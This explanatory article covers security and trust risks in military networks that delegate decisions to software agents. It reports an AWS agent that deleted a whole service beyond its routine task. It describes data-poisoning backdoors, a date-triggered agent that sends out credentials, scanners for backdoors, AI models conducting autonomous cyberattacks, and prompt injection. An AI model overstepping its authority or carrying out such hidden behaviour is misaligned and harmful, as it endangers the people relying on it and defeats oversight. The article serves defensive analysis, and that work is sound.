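# Information assurance for agent-based military networks: the security and trust risks of delegating decisions to software

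## What is an agent-based military network, and what must be assured in it?

An agent-based military network is a military computer network in which software agents do part of the work of staff officers, clerks and signallers. They gather information, exchange messages, recommend actions and sometimes carry them out. Armed forces have experimented with such networks since the late 1990s. In 2026 they became routine in the United States, where military staff have built more than a hundred thousand agents on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Information assurance is the older discipline of keeping military information, and the systems that carry it, fit for a commander to rely on. Agent-based networks need it because agents act on the information they receive. An agent can send out trucks in response to a false report that a person would once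 have had time to question.

### Agents, hosts and delegation

An agent is software that pursues an assigned goal by choosing and taking actions without a person directing each step. Johnstone (2011) writes in *Security aspects of sensor-based defence systems* that an agent initiates actions to satisfy a goal and interacts with other agents to achieve it. A thermostat is not an agent because it only senses and responds. Several agents that cooperate on a common goal form a multi-agent system. Johnstone adds that agents pursuing only their own goals would produce chaos in a battle, so a military system has to tie them to the goal of the mission.

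A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model with access to tools, data and memory. The model by itself only produces text. The August 2026 War on the Rocks commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and memory around the model and the loop that feeds the result of one step into the next. An agent's host is the computer or device it runs on, such as a server in a data centre, a tablet in a truck or the processor inside a sensor.

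The US military dictionary, as reproduced in NIST's *Command and Control*, defines command and control roughly as a formally designated commander exercising authority over assigned forces and directing them towards a mission. It lists the means as people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Agents belong among these means. No software is a designated commander, so any authority an agent exercises is delegated by a person.

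Delegation means giving an agent a task together with the authority to act on it. People tend to think more about the task than the authority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a civilian case first reported by the Financial Times. An Amazon Web Services agent called Kiro was assigned to upgrade a software service and purportedly chose to delete the whole service and start again. It needed nobody's permission to do so, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The agent had far too much authority for a routine task. A human subordinate can at least answer for the result. The *War on the Rocks* commentary, though otherwise enthusiastic about putting agents under military command, concedes that giving orders to software does not create accountability, and concludes that commanders must own all of the risk.

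### Five properties, and what happens without them

The US Department of Defense long defined information assurance by five properties: availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and non-repudiation. In 2014 it replaced the term with "cybersecurity", which keeps all five and adds preventing damage and restoring systems afterwards (*DoD Instructions Lead to Change in Cybersecurity Term*, 2014). Some of the best illustrations of these properties come from wars fought long before computers.

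Availability means that authorised users can reach information and systems when they need them. Russian attackers targeted KA-SAT, a commercial satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They disabled tens of thousands of modems without needing to read or forge any messages.

Information has integrity if nobody has altered it without authority and no accident has garbled it. During the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944, Admiral Nimitz radioed Admiral Halsey to ask where Task Force 34 was. Navy clerks padded messages with nonsense phrases to hinder codebreakers, and Halsey's radio room left the closing phrase, "the world wonders", in the text. Halsey took it for a rebuke, turned the battleships away from one Japanese force and arrived too late to catch the other. An adversary can also corrupt information deliberately.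 Johnstone describes a subverted camera that transmits a picture of a bare wall when a soldier is crouching beside the wall. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, exposes accidental damage, but it may not expose a deliberate change, because the attacker may be able to change the checksum to match.

Authentication establishes that a person, device or message is what it claims to be. In 1942 German counterintelligence in the occupied Netherlands captured a British-trained radio operator and forced him to transmit to London. He left out the security checks that would have shown he was transmitting freely. The procedure worked, but the people reading his messages ignored the omission, and over the following year or so the British parachuted some fifty operatives into German hands. Today's rules are stricter on paper. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014), which retired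 the term "information assurance", requires strong identification and authentication and bans anonymity on the department's systems.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the information. In 2009 it emerged that insurgents in Iraq had been able to record live video from American Predator drones with commercial software that cost about $26, because the video link had no encryption.

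Non-repudiation means that the sender of a message cannot later deny sending it, and the recipient cannot deny receiving it. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan sent the British cavalry a written order to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns", without saying which guns. Captain Nolan, who delivered the order, added something by word and gesture. The Light Brigade charged the wrong battery, and Nolan died in the first minutes. Raglan and the cavalry commander, Lord Lucan, then blamed each other, and no record could settle what Nolan had told Lucan. Software can keep a far better record, but a log entry showing which agent sent an order is of limited use if nobody can say who gave the agent its authority.

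All five properties concern the information and the systems that carry it. An order can arrive on time, unaltered, from the right sender, unread by the enemy and properly recorded, and still send a convoy into a minefield because the agent that drafted it reasoned badly. Information assurance is necessary for delegating decisions to software, but it is far from enough to justify doing so.

### Why military networks are harder

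Banks and power companies also need these five properties, but their equipment mostly stays in buildings they control. Armies leave sensors in fields, lose vehicles and retreat from command posts, so an enemy may pick up a working host with its cryptographic keys still inside, much as the Germans acquired a working radio and its operator. Johnstone considers public-key cryptography the obvious way to protect messages from sensors, but notes that storing the private key safely on each device remains a problem.

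Radio links are also unreliable. An enemy can jam them, hills and distance interrupt them, and units sometimes stop transmitting because it may give away their position. According to Johnstone, an idle wireless sensor uses about as much power as one that is receiving, so designers have a reason to switch idle sensors off to save battery, but a sensor that is off cannot hear its neighbours. A sensor that has stopped reporting could therefore be asleep, jammed, destroyed or in enemy hands. An agent that raises an alarm every time this happens is useless in the field, but if it ignores silent sensors, an attack on them can go unnoticed.

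Classification divides the network further, because military organisations keep information of different sensitivity on separate systems and strictly limit what may pass between them. Agents strain this arrangement because they are good at combining information. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, an executive at Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products. An organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply-chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, all properly protected, and somebody asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of weak points that no single document contained and that no one has classified.

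Schmorrow (2002), in *The DARPA Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) Program*, observed that coalition operations force commanders to connect foreign and incompatible systems as they are, at short notice.

Military assurance differs from ordinary reliability engineering mainly because the adversary adapts. Component failures follow statistical patterns that engineers can measure and plan for, but an opponent watches what the network does and changes tactics. If route-planning software always avoids roads with reported mines, the enemy can choose the route by making false reports. Testing therefore shows only how the system performs against the tactics the testers knew at the time.

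### From CoABS to language models

Many of these worries date from the first serious attempt to build such networks, the Control of Agent-Based Systems (CoABS) programme at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The programme ran for about five years and entered its last year in 2002. Hendler (2000), the programme manager, wrote in the slides *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)* that its goal was to develop ways "to safely control, coordinate and manage large systems of autonomous software agents". Agents were to accept a task in general terms, fetch the information they needed, solve the simple problems, help the user with the difficult ones, and act on the user's behalf. Safety was a concern because, according to Hendler, no existing algorithm, policy or mechanism could keep a large and varied population of agents from "dangerous or chaotic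 behavior". He listed clogged networks, system shutdowns and security holes among the consequences.

Schmorrow, who managed the programme in 2002, divided the work into three tasks. The first was an "agent grid", a layer of software with adapters that let old military systems exchange data with agents without a redesign. The second was a set of standards for how agents communicate with people, with other software and with each other. The third was a set of control strategies for supervising anything from a small team to thousands of agents, with guaranteed behaviour even on unreliable networks. The grid got as far as naval exercises. For control, a catalogue of the period, *Multi-Agent Systems in Defense and Security*, describes a demonstration in which six people, playing military officers, controlled more than 100 agents through a simulated re-run of the US relief effort after Hurricane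 Mitch. The ratio of agents to people is encouraging, but the demonstration did not test control against an enemy.

The Associated Press reported in *Computer Robots Gather Intelligence* (2001) that the military was already testing CoABS agents that searched images and intelligence data for targets and presented them to commanders faster than a person could. "It takes us too long to get the intelligence to a weapons system," said Hendler, who had just left DARPA.

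Other work concerned mobile agents, which Dartmouth College's *D'Agents and CoABS* describes as programs that move from host to host in a network under their own control. When a link is slow or broken, it can make sense to send the program to the data, let it work there, and have it return with the answer. But the program then runs on a machine its owner does not control, so researchers had to treat the host as possibly hostile.

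Much of this still applies to language-model agents. They coordinate by message, so a forged or altered message still does damage, and users still hand over authority along with tasks. Although these agents seldom move between hosts, it is still sound to distrust the host, because the model often runs on a supplier's servers or on hardware that an enemy could capture.

The interface has changed since the CoABS years, when agents exchanged messages in formal languages and one project in the catalogue aimed at dialogue rules that its designers could prove correct. DARPA also paid for a companion language, DAML, for annotating web pages so that agents could understand them. A language model can read the pages without these annotations. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also removes a barrier between orders and information, because both now reach the agent as ordinary prose.

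The other change is that nobody can list in advance what even one agent built on a language model will do. A programmer wrote the repertoire of an early agent and could in principle list it, and the chaos that Hendler feared came mostly from many such agents interacting. A language model can also fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard. The *War on the Rocks* commentary cites results from the evaluation group METR for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In all six attempts, the model solved a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, yet it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who has watched a lieutenant do a hard task well can usually assume the lieutenant can do an easy one, but cannot safely assume the same of a language model.

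### What is in use in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy built on seven "pace-setting projects". According to its *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, these include battle-management agents, swarms, and access to commercial AI models for the whole workforce through the GenAI.mil platform.

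The Department of War launched Agent Network, the second of the seven, in June. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. Palantir and Lumbra supply the core of the system. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that US forces already use. Lumbra, a newer firm run by military and intelligence veterans, makes software that coordinates agents.

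The announcement states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That limit is meaningful, but the software still has considerable influence. Software that draws up the options also determines which ones the commander does not see, and a commander who gets options in seconds may feel pressure to decide just as quickly. The strategy describes the project more broadly than the launch announcement does. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) paraphrases the strategy's description as covering everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but published no error rates with the launch.

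The agents that staff build for themselves are far more numerous. Agent Designer, a Google Gemini tool on GenAI.mil, lets any of the department's three million personnel describe a job in plain language and receive an agent that does it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises agents that perform multi-step tasks, take in data from various sources and can be shared by one person with a whole team. Breaking Defense, citing an unnamed Pentagon official, reported that by mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after the launch, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, with about 180,000 sessions a week at that point. A session is one user running one agent once. The average is roughly eleven sessions per agent, and since the popular agents account for thousands each, many others must have run only once or twice. The weekly figure also suggests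 that use had already dropped from an early average of at least 220,000 sessions a week.

Later counts of agents are harder to reconcile. In June, the Department of War (2026) reported over 1.6 million users and "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Days later, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the department's AI chief had given figures of 1.7 million users and "more than 100,000" custom agents. Both could be true, particularly if one figure includes agents that staff did not design, but neither is a reliable basis for a trend. The number of users is clearer, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the platform had passed that mark by September.

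Most of the work is clerical. Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, and a person is supposed to review each draft. The tool is approved for Impact Level 5, which permits unclassified work, some of it sensitive. Pentagon officials cite that approval as evidence of rigorous security controls, but it covers how the platform handles information, not what 103,000 home-made agents do with it. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, in Defense One, reports a defence intelligence security official's view that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official was keen on the technology and had no direct link to Agent Network.

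The department also wants to extend GenAI.mil beyond unclassified networks to more highly classified ones. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites a Politico report that a task force will assess how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks. Army Cyber Command is building agents to help defend and attack networks.

Other militaries are moving in the same direction, though less about their work is public. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command in 2025, and its advertised features included large language models. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of the same year promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this ambition has reached Chinese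 units.

American documents from late 2026 may say "super intelligence", or SI, where they once said AI, because President Trump ordered executive agencies on 29 September to change the term. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that SI covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, and that older regulations and contracts can stay as they are. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found "AI" and "SI" side by side on government web pages in December. A logistics official who calls data "SI-ready" means that ordinary AI software can use it.

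### An example: supplying a brigade

Supply is a good example because the stakes are high, the decisions repeat daily, and the military has wanted to automate them for decades. LOGGY, one of the projects in the early catalogue, used agents to help commanders work out what supplies a manoeuvre would need. A later DARPA programme, UltraLog, tried to make logistics agents that could survive an attack. The Defense Logistics Agency now handles about 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), and is preparing its data so that software can predict shortages.

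The following hypothetical network keeps a brigade of about four thousand soldiers in the field supplied with fuel, ammunition and water.

| Part | Where it runs | What it takes in | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor agents | Small computers on fuel tanks, trucks and roadside cameras | Their own instruments | Send reports |
| Fusion agent | Server at brigade headquarters | Sensor reports and written reports from units | Update the operational picture, the shared map of who and what is where |
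| Planning agent (a language-model agent) | The same server | The operational picture, supply requests, weather, messages in plain text | Propose loads and routes |
| Dispatch agent | Communications server that holds the key for signing orders | Plans that carry the officer's approval | Send orders to tablets in the trucks |
| Supply officer | A person at a screen | The proposal and the operational picture | Approve, change or refuse |

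On an ordinary night, the sensor agents on one battalion's tanks report that fuel will run out by noon. The fusion agent adds this to the operational picture, which also includes a camera image showing the northern bridge intact. The planning agent proposes sending six fuel tankers over that bridge at 04:00, with a slower southern road as the alternative. The officer reads the proposal, checks the map and approves. The dispatch agent signs the order and sends it to the drivers, who set off.

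Suppose the enemy destroyed the bridge at midnight and captured the camera, which keeps sending yesterday's picture. The camera still holds a valid key, so the fusion agent accepts the report. The planning agent then reasons correctly from a false map. The officer looks at the map, as the procedure requires, and it matches the proposal because both are based on the same camera's report. The officer approves the proposal, and the dispatch agent checks for an approval and finds a genuine one.

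## How can an agent be compromised through its host, its model or its supplier?

In the supply example, the enemy only had to capture a camera and did not need to break any software. An agent or its host is compromised when it serves an attacker's purposes, wholly or in part. Besides capturing the machine, an attacker can tamper with the language model that makes the agent's decisions, or work through a company that supplies the model, tools or updates.

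### Four directions of attack

The best-known classification of these threats dates from the era of mobile agents. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) groups them by who attacks whom. NIST, the US standards agency, published it as Special Publication 800-19. In it, "platform" means a host together with the software that runs agents on it.

An agent can attack its platform. It may pose as another agent to reach services it isn't authorized to use, read someone else's data, or use so much computing power that the machine stalls. The brigade's fusion agent and planning agent share a server, so if an enemy or a programming error leaves the planning agent stuck in endless route calculations, the operational picture could freeze.

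Agents can also attack each other. A sensor agent under enemy control could report that an empty fuel tank is full, or send so many reports that the fusion agent falls behind. Repudiation is another threat between agents. If the planning agent has no record of a plan that the dispatch agent signed, somebody has to work out whose records are wrong.

The captured camera is an example of a platform attacking an agent. The sensor agent's code may be unaltered, but the enemy controls the device and decides what the agent sees. The headquarters server would be a more valuable target, because whoever controls it can change the planning agent's proposal before the officer sees it.

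The remaining class covers attacks from outside the platform, including ordinary hacking of the operating system and attacks by agents elsewhere on the network. One of these, replaying a recorded message, needs very little skill. An enemy who records Monday's signed order for six fuel tankers can send it again on Tuesday, and the signature will still be valid. The dispatch agent therefore has to include a serial number or an expiry time in what it signs.

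NIST withdrew the publication in 2018 because technology had become much more complex. The four classes still make a good checklist, but some of the assumptions behind them no longer hold. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, most agent systems of the time were built on the assumption that an agent's home platform had no flaws or trapdoors. A brigade that rents its language model from a company cannot assume that. Designers in 1999 also did not have to worry about prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a sentence in a supply request, redirects it.

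### Why the host has the upper hand

Whoever controls the machine an agent runs on also controls the memory that holds it. They can read or change the agent's code and data, copy the agent or shut it down. They can also give it false information, because the agent gets the time, its location and the contents of files from the host. Ordinary encryption protects an agent in transit but not while it is running, because the processor needs decrypted instructions.

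Kassab and Voas, in *Agent Trustworthiness*, a 1998 paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, reported that researchers considered this the hardest security problem of mobile agents, with little prospect of a solution. Kassab and Voas therefore aimed to detect tampering rather than prevent it. Their tool embeds small checks in the agent, which send its owner snapshots of the agent's state and surroundings. A program on the owner's side then compares each snapshot with what the owner considers reasonable. The sensor agent on the bridge camera, for example, might send a picture's average brightness along with the time, so that a bright picture at 02:00 raises an alarm. An enemy who anticipated this check would replay a night-time picture. Kassab and Voas acknowledge that their checks are not foolproof and claim only that they make tampering harder to hide.

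A language-model agent is even more exposed to a hostile host, because its standing instructions, its notes and the messages it has read all pass through memory as plain prose. An intruder on the headquarters server could read the brigade's supply position without reverse-engineering anything, and could change the agent's behaviour by editing a sentence.

Signed code is the most common protection. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the program and encrypts it with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the program is the one the signer approved. This protects the code on its way to the host but not the data the agent gathers later, and a hostile host can skip the check. A signature also shows only who signed the code, but Jansen and Karygiannis warned that many users had come to treat it as proof that software was safe, which they thought could end in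 disaster.

Execution tracing lets the owner prove tampering afterwards. Each host keeps a signed log of the agent's operations and gives the owner a fingerprint of it. If a result looks suspicious, the owner demands the full log and checks whether the agent's code could have produced it. The logs are large, and nobody looks at them until something seems wrong, by which time the tankers may have left. Checking is harder when the agent uses a language model, because these models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run may legitimately differ from the first.

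Replication protects the result by running several copies of the agent on different hosts and accepting the majority answer, so one captured host cannot decide the outcome. This takes more computing power and depends on the copies failing independently. Three planning agents on three servers could all wrongly recommend the northern bridge if they relied on the same camera.

Encrypted computation protects an agent's secrets while the agent runs. The agent's owner converts a function into an encrypted form that the host can run without learning what it computes, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. An agent could then sign a message on an enemy's machine without exposing its key. According to Kassab and Voas, this worked only for polynomials and rational functions in 1998. The cryptographer Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to compute any function on encrypted data, but the method is still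 far slower than ordinary computing, a serious obstacle for something as large as a language model. Encrypted computation also does not stop the host from replaying the agent, or from feeding it chosen inputs and studying the answers.

Trusted hardware comes closest to protecting an ordinary agent while it runs. The processor keeps the agent in an encrypted area of memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read, and it can send attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software is running there. This protects well against a dishonest administrator or a remote hacker, but less well against someone with physical access to the machine. A military has to plan for physical attacks because the enemy can capture its vehicles. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory,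 to extract keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors.

### Splitting a key among five hosts

The brigade's dispatch server holds the key for signing orders, so an enemy who captures that server can command every truck. One remedy is to ensure that no single host holds the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for doing this in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

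Suppose the key is the number 10. (A real key might have 77 digits.) All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 19, so every result lies between 0 and 18. A trusted computer picks two random numbers, here 7 and 1, and forms the curve

f(x) = 10 + 7x + x² (mod 19).

It gives each host one point on the curve and then erases the key and the random numbers.

| Host | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
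| Share, f(x) | 18 | 9 | 2 | 16 | 13 |

The key is the value of the curve at zero, and any three points are enough to find it. For hosts 1, 2 and 3 the formula is

key = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 54 − 27 + 2 = 29,

which leaves a remainder of 10. Other trios use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Suppose the enemy captures hosts 1 and 2. The first two terms come to 27, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the key is 8 plus whatever host 3 holds. Host 3 could hold any number from 0 to 18, and each gives a different key. All 19 keys remain equally likely, so the enemy has learned nothing about the key from the two shares. Cutting the key's digits into five pieces would be much less secure, because two captured pieces would reveal two-fifths of the digits.

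The capture still helps the enemy in other ways. The enemy now needs only one more share, and may obtain it months later unless the brigade issues new ones. The brigade has only three hosts left, so one flat battery stops it signing orders. A captured host can also submit a false share and spoil the reconstruction, although extensions of the scheme detect this. The worst mistake would be to let hosts release their shares to any group member that requests them, because a captured host could then request the third share.

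The key is also vulnerable during reconstruction, because the machine that does this briefly holds the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid the problem by having each host compute part of a signature from its own share, so no machine ever assembles the key.

Designers of mobile-agent systems also used key splitting. The patent *System and method for secure ad hoc mobile communications and applications*, based on a December 2003 application, describes mobile agents that carry pieces of a private key around a wireless network of handheld computers. The agents move as people move, to keep the pieces within a suitable network distance of the key's owner. That keeps the key usable, but hosts close to each other on a radio network are often physically close too, so one ambush could capture several of them.

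### Models that arrive compromised

Protecting the host achieves little if the model was already compromised when it arrived. A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training as the model processes text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text to teach the model something harmful. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights the way an auditor reads code.

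*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

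A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is a nuisance, but it does not give an attacker control of an agent. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, the backdoor slowly faded when they continued training the model on clean text.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the initial training text of three small models, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that could run commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that looks like an ordinary file path, the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the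 middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rarer trigger, planted in material the agent reads, worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never misbehaved. They also did as well as clean ones on capability tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size after initial training. They would therefore pass an acceptance test that measures only how well an agent does its job.

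Even taken together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents can hijack a military agent. The 92.7% figure required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run that used only the rarer trigger. However, the attack grew stronger with model size, and the largest model in the study is tiny by commercial standards. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable but lacked the resources to test this.

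An attacker who can modify a finished model has an easier job. Companies release many models as open weights, files that anyone can download, alter and share again. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026, then adds a hidden step that sends out login credentials. Testers who examined it in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong unless they had set the system date to 2026.

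### What detection can find

Some backdoor scanners are useful. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the data used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It does not need to know the trigger in advance, and the search is easier because an approximate trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

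The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a commercial model only over a network cannot scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the output varies, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

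Triggers without a fixed wording are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. A military trigger of this kind might be any discussion of a particular river crossing, with no fixed phrase for a scanner to recover.

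*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering about 800 purpose-built backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. A much cruder method, which tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the list included the trigger by design. The comparison also assumes that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, which is reasonable for an auditor with a specific worry but optimistic for anyone else. The study also found that being unusually easy to jailbreak is a useful warning sign that a model has been tampered with,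 even if nobody can find the trigger.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly. However, those models had known, deliberately planted backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might train the model to evade it.

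Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually do something harmful, and a separate program can inspect the command before it runs. *SilentCall* also proposes inspecting the agent's calls to its tools. Such checks work well for the dispatch agent, which has no legitimate reason to download a program, but badly for the planning agent, because a proposal to use a dangerous road looks much like any other proposal.

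### Depending on a supplier

The brigade's planning agent also depends on weather feeds, mapping software and the code that connects them to the model. Each may come from a different company and contain other companies' components. A weakness in any of them can make the agent vulnerable.

The model can change without anyone in the brigade touching it. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model under the same name, and every agent that relies on it changes at once. The supplier may have good reasons, such as fixing a security flaw, but earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer in use. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask more broadly whether military purchasing can keep pace with products that depend on changing data and models.

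The Pentagon has addressed part of this in an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which its chief information officer signed on 31 August 2026 and which took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In it, the Department of War (DoW, 2026) requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". The record is to work like a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, so that officials can trace what a model helped to write if it turns out to have a backdoor.

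The wording covers only AI that writes or tests software, and does not clearly require a record of which model version recommended a particular route. Other paragraphs help somewhat. DoW requires a bill of materials that includes commercial components, and wants teams to assess third-party software for doubtful origins and foreign influence. Teams must also set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. Monitoring should reveal an update that makes an agent worse at its job, but would probably miss a backdoor like Hu's, which left performance unchanged.

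A fierce dispute about supplier risk concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. A commander would not want to discover during an operation that a supplier had changed what the software will do, and a company that has already objected to some military uses may seem more likely to make such a change. The main argument on Anthropic's side is that the government punished it for stating its position. A federal court in California agreed in August 2026, ruling that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.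 A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can also decline the contract without declaring the supplier a danger.

On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, accepting the government's security argument. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company filed its request on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

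The technical concern is sound, but it applies to every company that trains or hosts a model for the military. Excluding one supplier leaves the military with the same exposure to the others. Running a fixed copy of the model on government servers would prevent silent changes, but it would also slow security fixes and would not protect against a backdoor already in the weights.

### The falling price of a break-in

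Most of these attacks on hosts and suppliers require breaking into a well-protected network, and few people can do that. AI is making the skill much more widely available. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe what they call the first documented autonomous cyberattack, which took place in September 2025. The attackers used Claude to direct freely available hacking tools with little human help. The model made mistakes, but the attack still compromised several networks.

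Progress since then has been rapid. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised a far tougher network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and planted no way in, and the models had to do original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

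The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. An alert defender might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. Tests also show limits to what these models can do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

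Even so, the institute thinks its result supports rating both models "Critical". OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Dotterrer and colleagues, of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, add that an individual can field automated attacks with little infrastructure, while automated defence takes extensive integration, validation and coordination. A brigade's network differs from a corporate one, and much of it has no connection to the internet. But a captured truck tablet may provide a connection, and each attempt costs only a few hundred dollars, so an enemy can afford to try this against every brigade.

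## How can hostile text take control of a working agent?

An enemy can influence the planning agent without breaking into the brigade's network, because the agent's job is reading what other people write. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a language model reads, so that it follows them as if they were orders. When the instructions arrive in a document, message or web page that the agent retrieves, researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. The attacker needs no malware and can write the attack in ordinary English.

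### Why orders and data look alike

Before a language model runs, the software around it assembles one long text. For the planning agent, this text begins with standing instructions that describe its task and limits. The officer's request comes next, followed by whatever the agent has retrieved, such as supply requests and road reports. The software splits all of this into tokens, which are short chunks of text. The model calculates a likely next token from all the earlier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the result is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool.

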